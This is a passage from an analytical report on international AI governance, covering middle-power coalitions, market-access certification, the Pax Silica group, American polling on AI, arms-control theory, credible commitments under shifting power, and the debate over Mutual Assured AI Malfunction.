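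A third strategy is to act as a broker between the great powers by hosting talks, drafting texts, or providing inspectors whom both sides trust. Britain did some of this when it invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Dennis and colleagues credit the summits that followed with bringing China into discussions of safety. Ireland's early campaign for a nuclear treaty shows that a small state can put a subject on the agenda years before the superpowers take it up.

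Brokers gain a say in the rules, which most countries now lack. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major initiatives on governing AI, while the rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them. But the great powers can negotiate without a broker, as the United States and China did over their incident channel in 2026. A broker also has nothing to withhold from great powers that ignore it, and it cannot guarantee anyone access to a model.

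The most ambitious strategy is a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which middle powers would start without waiting for a superpower to join. Under one design, the treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and the world's population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. Penalties for dangerous research would increase in agreed steps, from sanctions to complete economic isolation, and members would claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. The designers hope that each superpower would eventually see more advantage in joining and isolating its rival than in racing.

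The population requirement is hard to meet. Rich democracies contain far less than a fifth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries, which might ask for benefits in return. Members would also lose American and Chinese AI services that their hospitals and companies already rely on. The designers concede that even total isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to superintelligence and, with it, complete victory. Using force at that point would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. The strategy makes most sense for governments that consider superintelligence a threat to their survival, and few governments have acted as if they believe this.

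### Certification and access to markets

Middle powers have one asset that does not depend on advanced chips, which is their customers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe a way to use access to markets to spread safety rules. Their scheme leaves out military AI and works as follows:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum safety standards with help from national regulators and companies.
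2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. It might require licences for AI companies, for models that take more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits states rather than companies, and certifies those whose laws meet the standards and whose regulators can enforce them.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and refuse to export advanced chips to them.
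5. A state that fails to apply these bans can lose its own certificate.

International agreements are often hard to enforce because punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the state that does it, so every state would prefer to leave it to the others. The last step makes enforcement the default, because each state has to punish outsiders to keep its own access to the market.

A state outside the scheme would want to join to protect its export income and its supply of chips. Suppose a country earns $20 billion a year in profit from exporting products that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion a year. It gains by joining once members account for more than 15% of its export market. A poorer state could join cheaply by asking the organisation to monitor its companies, and would have a say in setting the standards.

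By the same arithmetic, the withdrawal of one key state could lead others to leave. If members account for 40% of the country's market and a large economy that accounts for 30% leaves, only 10% remains, and the country should leave too. That gives the next member less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The scheme is modelled on existing arrangements for aviation, shipping and finance. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These cases show that states will change their laws to keep their access to markets, though aircraft are much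 easier to stop at a border than software. A company could use an uncertified model to design a product or write its code without leaving any trace in the product.

China's position would be a further problem. If China stayed outside, members would have to ban a large share of the world's AI products or ignore their own rule, because so many developers build on Chinese open models. If it joined, American officials would worry about what Chinese experts learned while helping to write the standards. To limit such leaks, Trager and colleagues would have each company inspected by its home government, but they admit that some useful standards require knowledge of the latest methods. The scheme could start with a smaller group of like-minded states, which would be quicker to organise but less attractive to join.

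### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States already leads a group that uses access to AI technology as an incentive, though its terms are much looser. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. India joined in February 2026. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists 20 countries and the EU as members by June, while *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

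On 15 November 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the State Department's announcement. The signatories set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and called for cooperation in enforcing their own rules against outside control of them. VOA reports that they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also plan working groups on five subjects:

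- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security of AI systems

The American gain is fairly clear. The State Department said in 2025 that the group was not meant to isolate any one country, but Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, was blunter in remarks on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He said the United States must win the AI race and make American-led systems "the global default". Partners that buy American technology and guard it closely would help with both. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

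The partners' gains are harder to measure. Israel hopes to rely less on outside suppliers and to contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's news agency WAM, describes meetings with American technology companies and discussions of what the groups could deliver within six months. The declaration's preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not guarantee it, and nothing in the State Department's summary would stop Washington from repeating the June cutoff. For now, the partners are helping to protect American technology in the hope of better treatment.

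Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Its most obvious gap in November was in chipmaking, because the Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. ASML's machines and TSMC's factories would be the hardest parts of the supply chain to replace. The United States still needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to keep advanced chips from China, so the two are in a stronger position than most to ask for guaranteed access in return.

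## Winning support at home and standing abroad

A government may want an agreement for reasons that have little to do with what other countries give in return. A deal can please voters, win credit for a leader, constrain the next government, protect a ruling party or make a country look responsible. Some of these gains come at signing, whether or not anyone complies later, so they can lead governments to sign agreements that change very little.

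### What American voters want

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

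Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

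Answers about China depend more on the wording. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to stay competitive with China. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April chose stricter rules even when told they might give China the lead. Many people apparently want both safety and competitiveness, and put safety first when they have to choose.

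Support extends to drastic measures. In September, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill is domestic legislation, but Gallup has found majorities for multilateral cooperation in developing AI. Supporting such cooperation is still far from accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

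### Why caution need not become pressure for a treaty

A candidate can lose more votes than they gain by supporting a popular limit on AI, if its opponents are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose 80% of voters favour a limit but only one in fifty of them votes on that issue. Supporting the limit then wins the candidate 1.6% of the electorate. If the other 20% oppose it and one in ten of them votes on it, the candidate loses 2%.

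Voters also have no obvious party to support on AI. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it well. In Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, but voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

A government can satisfy much of this demand without negotiating with other countries, by testing models or licensing companies at home. It can also do less than that. 최 reports that on 29 September, after a lunch with the heads of AI companies, Trump announced an agreement on self-regulation in place of legal rules.

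The belief that China is ahead in AI could help an American politician win support for a treaty. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead, while only 12% think the United States is. Someone who believes China is ahead may see a mutual limit as a way to hold it back. Most experts would disagree that China is ahead, but the argument might still win votes.

### Why hawks can find approval easier

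A leader can take credit for a deal immediately, while the burden of keeping it comes later and often falls on someone else. Leaders therefore have reason to prefer short texts and summit announcements to inspection rules that take years to negotiate. They still have to persuade people at home that the deal is sound, which is easier for a leader with a reputation for toughness.

Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could visit China in 1972 without many Americans suspecting him of being soft on communism. Suppose half of all possible deals with a rival are good. A hawk supports 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, while a dove supports all the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A voter who can't judge the terms should be about 89% confident that a deal is good if the hawk supports it, but only 59% confident if the dove does.

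Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, agree that doves have less credibility but argue that they can make up for it. A dovish president needs the endorsement of well-informed legislators, and usually gets it by increasing defence efforts that the treaty doesn't cover. Using a formal model and paired comparisons of major arms control treaties, they conclude that doves do not necessarily fail more often, but concede more to get the same support.

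To win Senate support for Barack Obama's New START treaty with Russia, the White House promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had passed without a vote against, although it was also much simpler and had no inspections of its own. A president who had campaigned on the dangers of AI might similarly have to offer more military AI or tighter export controls, and either could make Beijing doubt the deal.

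### Trump as a possible dealmaker

Trump fits the role of the hawk. Few people suspect him of exaggerating the dangers of AI, and 54% of Republicans already think it is developing too fast, so his own voters might support an agreement if he made one.

His statements in autumn 2026 make this advantage less certain. In mid-September he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, in early October he was still resisting a slowdown because of China, and by late November he was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi. A hawk's endorsement is valuable because people think he would have rejected a bad deal. If his position changes every few weeks, a sceptical senator can say he supports the deal only because he wants a successful summit.

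Trump would also have to explain why the country needed protection from something he had called a hoax. He may not persuade many people outside his party, since 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. The research on hawks suggests that he could win support for a deal more easily than a dove could, but it gives no reason to expect him to want one.

### Binding the next government

A US president can avoid the Senate by making a deal on his own authority, but his successor can leave it just as easily. Obama agreed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and Trump left it in 2018. A leader who expects the next government to be reckless with AI has a reason to choose a full treaty, accepting limits on his own conduct in order to limit his successor's. Governments have used investment treaties to bind their successors. A government that welcomes foreign companies can sign a treaty that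 makes it expensive for a later government to regulate them.

Chips that need regular authorisation from several governments would make the commitment harder to reverse, since a new president who wanted to leave the agreement would first have to replace or alter the chips.

A leader who wants an agreement to bind his political rivals may need their votes to ratify it. They are most likely to agree when neither party knows who will govern next, since the agreement then gives each some protection from the other. So far, there is little sign that the wish to bind rivals has shaped AI diplomacy. Biden's administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the United States did not ratify it, and the signature did little to bind Trump.

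### How political upheaval can lead to arms control

Changes of government destroy some agreements and make others possible. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that adversaries become more likely to sign arms control agreements when domestic upheaval in one, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes the other less sure of its old judgement of its rival. This can happen even if the other side can't tell whether things have changed for the better.

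The effect of new doubts depends on what states previously believed about each other. States that trusted each other may have relied on informal restraint, and doubt leads them to hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement, and doubting this expectation gives them a reason to risk one, but only with intensive monitoring.

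An illustrative example, simpler than Vaynman's model, shows how one calculation can lead to both paths. The numbers are a state's payoffs, including the cost of monitoring.

| Arrangement | Rival complies | Rival cheats | Best choice if the chance of cheating is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal restraint | 10 | −20 | below 12.5% |
| Agreement with light monitoring | 9 | −13 | 12.5% to 25% |
| Agreement with intensive monitoring | 6 | −4 | 25% to 60% |
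| No restraint | 0 | 0 | above 60% |

A state hedges if its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 10% to 20%, but takes the risk if that estimate falls from 90% to 55%, even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. Vaynman's (2014) dissertation tested the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007. It found that leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences, and that their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship.

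The main case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm election. In September 1987, Reagan's officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The two sides signed the treaty that December, and it included on-site inspections.

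Vaynman also examines three other agreements:

- **Egypt and Israel, 1979.** Food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel came before a closely monitored peace treaty.
- **India and Pakistan, 1999.** After a modest thaw and changes of leader in both countries, they signed the Lahore Declaration, a lightly monitored hedge. They were fighting at Kargil within months.
- **Iran, 2015.** The nuclear deal followed the election of a new Iranian president in 2013, but the two sides were far from equal in power.

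The 1987 case also has a simpler explanation. Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, so Washington may have signed because of his concessions rather than because it was unsure of him. The statistical results make it more likely that uncertainty played some part, but other conditions clearly matter too, since upheaval is common and agreements are rare.

### What this would imply for AI

Vaynman's evidence comes from military agreements, so applying it to AI is an inference. The United States and China mostly expect the worst of each other, so an agreement to limit AI would have to come by the riskier path. Trump's changing statements and the November midterm elections gave Beijing reasons to doubt its old view of Washington. Washington has had less reason to revise its view of Beijing, because Xi has led China since 2012. A new leader in China could therefore help an agreement more than another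 change in American rhetoric.

The opportunity would be useless without an acceptable way to monitor compliance. If the burden of intensive monitoring were 7 in the example instead of 4, perhaps because it exposed too many secrets, intensive monitoring would never be the best choice, and the fall from 90% to 55% would not lead to an agreement.

Hedging may be more relevant to American allies. They used to rely on informal access to American models, but they lost access to the most advanced ones for a few weeks in June 2026, which gives them a reason to want a written promise.

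### China's concern with party security

Xi has to protect the Communist Party's hold on power, even though he does not face a national election. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The minister of state security's warning about AI in the hands of "hostile forces" reflects the same concern.

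This gives Beijing a reason to seek some agreements. Its Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Western governments dislike foreign interference too, but they would not accept wording that treated uncensored news as an attack. The party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it also has reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. Xi's calls for human control could reflect that fear or, just as easily, an ordinary concern for safety.

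The Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own security makes verification harder. Foreign inspectors who interviewed researchers, or whistleblowers who reported to an international body, would weaken the party's control over information. Beijing could therefore see the independent safety checks that some American voters want as a political threat.

### Joining a treaty for the sake of reputation

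Research on human rights treaties helps explain why governments join agreements they may not intend to keep. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries and found that countries that had ratified treaties often behaved no better than expected, and sometimes worse. Ratifying lets a government express support for a principle and win approval for doing so, and because monitoring is weak, it may face few consequences for a breach.

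Beth Simmons is more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that some governments ratify treaties insincerely for short-term praise, but others mean it. Treaties can also improve conduct where citizens have both a reason and the means to use them in courts and protests, especially in countries between autocracy and stable democracy. A government that signs only for praise can therefore face pressure at home to comply later.

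The Council of Europe's AI convention has several features of a treaty that requires little of its members. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. Members can also choose how to deal with private companies. Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, which it adopted before signing the convention.

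Ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and eleven more had signed by June 2026. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, but only 15 of the Council's 46 members have signed in their own name. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party to have done so in late October.

States have been slow to ratify the convention even though joining seems to demand little of them, perhaps because a signature already earns most of the praise and leaves parliaments little reason to hurry. Some governments may also be taking the duties seriously and preparing their laws first. According to the Council of Europe, countries that did not help to negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, so China's absence is not evidence of hostility.

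A limit on training frontier models would mostly concern research, defence and national security, where the convention requires the least. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who would accept such a limit.

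## Making promises believable when power is shifting

Some governments sign treaties they do not mean to keep, so other states may doubt even a sincere promise. That doubt is most dangerous when one state is about to become much stronger than the rest. A rival that expects the stronger state to dominate it may attack while it still can, or rush its own AI project and skip precautions. A state that does not want to dominate others can therefore gain by limiting its own freedom, if its rivals believe the limit will hold.

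### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side may hide or exaggerate its strength and determination. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal, but at least one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop it from doing so.

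A commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even when the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, as they do in Fearon's model. In his example, German and Austrian leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing power would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

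Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Let *Δ* be the rise in one state's chance of winning a war between one round of bargaining and the next, and *d* the fraction of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy 20% of the benefits, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. A rise of 50 points in one step would lead to war, but the same rise spread over five steps of 10 points need not, because at each step a war would destroy more than the declining state could gain by fighting now instead of later.

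A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore the worst case, and the loser might be unable to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with the nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must exceed 9,100 when *π* is 10%, but only about 122 when *π* is 90%. The paper assumes that a state with AI under its control would dominate its rival completely, so fear of retaliation would no longer restrain it.

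States could avoid some of these wars if they could see what their rivals were building. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up, the threat of attack deters it, so a preventive war requires uncertainty. AI creates a lot of uncertainty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, notes that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity, but not what algorithms it is running.

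Fearon adds that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

### The problem of promising restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even with that advantage. They see two obstacles to making such a decision believable.

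The power shift problem is that today's conduct and penalties may mean little once the United States is far stronger. A fine that is enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The type shift problem is that a government's "type", or how much it would want to exploit its advantage, can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and a leader's own aims may change as domination comes within reach.

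**Example 1. The penalty for breaking a promise is too small.** Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is 10. Either kind of government will make the promise to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready. The aggressive one will later break it for a net gain of 90. A rival therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of government it faces.

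If the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 100, both governments would still make it, and the rival still couldn't tell them apart. But the rival would no longer need to, because even the aggressive government would do better by keeping its word. In Patell and Guest's model, too, the penalty must at least match the gain from domination. A promise can reveal a government's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive government would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused.

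### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action whose cost lets others infer something about a state's intentions or changes what the state will want to do later. There are four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | It has paid anyway | Mobilising troops |
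| Instalment costs | Later | It pays anyway | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Leaving assets with a third party |

Tying hands works only if someone is willing and able to punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an enemy if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because the United States would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have grown rich peacefully, but they doubt it would be enough.

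Sunk and instalment costs work less well, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding an early war. Suppose that either government would lose 50 in a war. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 50 to prevent it. An aggressive one would accept up to 150, because it would also keep its chance of gaining 100 from domination. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too.

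Reducible costs are more promising because the state gets its money back only if it keeps the agreement. They don't depend on voters or powerful foreigners to punish a violation. But the sum at stake would still have to match the gain from domination, which might be far more than any legislature would approve.

### Why partial reassurance can be enough

These conditions are demanding because they assume that the United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals are unlikely to be so sure.

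For a second example, suppose a rival is unsure whether the United States will dominate it. It would lose 100 if dominated and 40 if it fought to prevent this. If it puts the chance of domination at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it attacks only when *p* is above 40%. Reassurance that lowers *p* from 50% to 35% prevents the war, even though the rival still sees a substantial risk of domination.

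The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether Washington would use it to dominate others. If it thinks each is 80% likely, it puts the chance of all three at about 51% and attacks. Lowering only the last estimate to 60% brings the combined chance down to about 38%. The promise may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until then.

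This favours modest measures that would be too weak on their own. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Such measures need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which might exclude an attack by AI-designed weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in a day. Some measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

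### Removing the option to dominate

A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuses to use them even when its operator asks.

Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. Rivals would have to be confident both that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. An AI that would never design a weapon could still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the same limits.

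In principle, each generation of AI could refuse to help build the next unless the next had the same guarantee. That would be technically very hard. It also conflicts with the safety aim of keeping an AI system's goals changeable in case people got them wrong, because the guarantee would deliberately prevent some changes.

### Escrow, shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest describe three more drastic mechanisms, which they consider speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

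Escrow needs the least new technology. A third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Returning them on a fixed date would not work well, since the United States could wait until then and attack. One solution is to keep a large stock of AI chips in a country the United States has little control over, while American companies use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to seize them first, but it would then have to strike two targets at once.

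Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they stop unauthorised people from launching, not the government. Shields would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to check that nobody had removed the constraints. Shields would also have to resist deception from both sides. The US government might fake an enemy attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Current machine learning systems are too easy to fool to meet this requirement.

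A simpler version would disable a missile when it entered a rival's airspace. This would require tracking only the missile's location, not determining who started the war. But such missiles could not be used to retaliate, so a country could not rely on them to deter a nuclear attack.

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying some of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a loosely similar provision, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a participant reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Automatic degradation would be riskier, because a false alarm or a forged signal could cripple an innocent state's defences. An override would reduce that risk but might also let an attacker escape the penalty. The attacker could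 also build new systems outside the scheme.

### Promises to share future AI wealth

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that if the first country to build superintelligence could guarantee to share the resulting abundance, its rivals would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. But it is difficult to make such a guarantee believable, whether the country offers money, computing power or access to its models.

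In Powell's model, a strong state will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than it could get by fighting. If it would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, it can expect to get *p*(1 − *d*) by force. The most it can credibly promise the other state is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), which shrinks as *p* rises.

| | Chance of winning (*p*) | Destruction (*d*) | Largest credible share |
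|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI breakthrough | 70% | 20% | 44% |
| After it | 99% | 2% | 3% |

A decisive advantage makes the leader more likely to win a war and reduces its losses from fighting, and both effects shrink the share it has reason to concede. A weaker state that accepts a promised share of, say, 40% today can therefore expect the leader to renege later, even if both governments are sincere now.

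Abundance makes the problem less severe. If AI made the world economy twenty times larger, a 3% share would equal 60% of today's economy, and a leading state that rich might give more out of generosity. But money would not protect the recipient's independence, and the recipient would have no way to insist on the gift.

An almost irrevocable technical commitment would have to make up for this lost bargaining power. Putting the obstacles that Patell and Guest describe together, it would have to do at least five things:

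- take effect before the leader gains its advantage
- promise something that keeps its value, such as a percentage of computing capacity instead of a fixed sum
- put the benefits where the leader cannot easily take them back
- cover later AI systems as well as current ones
- let recipients check all this while they can still resist

Chips on the recipients' own territory meet the third condition better than remote access does, but they still need replacing, and the leader may control the supply. Software alone is weaker because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, if a commitment depends on how an AI agent behaves, the user can shut the agent down. Even treaty-following agents running on hardware that foreigners can check would be little help if the leader could replace both the agents and the hardware.

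A permanent agreement would preserve any mistakes in it along with the good terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". A state that can bind itself to share wealth could also bind itself to carry out a threat. Its rivals might also press it for unreasonable promises, because it could no longer refuse by saying that it had no way to guarantee them.

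### Objections to restraint

Some Americans would see any reassurance as an undue concession. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would do it great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. Patell and Guest's argument is good as long as the promise covers only rivals' survival and sovereignty, but it is weaker if rivals also demand chips or a veto over American research.

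A decisive strategic advantage may also be impossible if nuclear retaliation remains too dangerous to risk. But rivals act on what they believe, and a mistaken fear of such an advantage could start a war. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. However, a rival that seriously doubts such an advantage is possible should be easier to reassure.

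The hardest objection is that a government cannot make promises on behalf of its successors. In Example 2, a rival that completely trusted the current president would still attack if it believed there was more than a 40% chance that an aggressive successor would dominate it. Assurances from each new government would help, but only a law or technical constraint that outlasts the government deals with the problem directly.

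*The Manhattan Trap* goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. That may be true of a public statement, but it does not rule out Patell and Guest's more modest aim. A signal can prevent an attack by making a rival believe domination is less likely, even if domination would be just as bad for the rival as before.

### Deterrence through sabotage

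Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer an alternative that does not depend on trusting the leader. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that American assurances about superintelligence would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could build trust deliberately.

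Researchers at RAND led by Iskander Rehman doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded. Suppose success is worth 100, trying costs 20, and sabotage works 70% of the time. Trying then brings an average gain of 10, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 80% of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state continues, because the state must spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate exposes its intentions. These effects would slow a determined state but might not stop it.

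The threat also requires rivals to see what is happening in time to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if the time proved shorter. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the United States or China could get decisively ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. If they are right, states have less reason to sabotage each other.

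Escalation is the greatest danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage such protection, and they argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that states might attack without a formal doctrine. But they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make sabotage politically easier. In Example 2, if the rival lost 10 instead of 40 by stopping the project, it would act whenever it put the chance of domination above 10%.

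How urgent this is depends on how likely a preventive attack would be without new policy, and estimates vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette's group expects that AI probably won't cause a major war. Rendall and colleagues point to a less direct route to war, in which an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

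Other researchers look for stability without threats of preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving projects open to sabotage. Resilience can also reassure a state that is behind, without requiring it to believe anyone's promise. If better defences reduced the rival's loss from American dominance in Example 2 from 100 to 60, the rival would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above about 67%.

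## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

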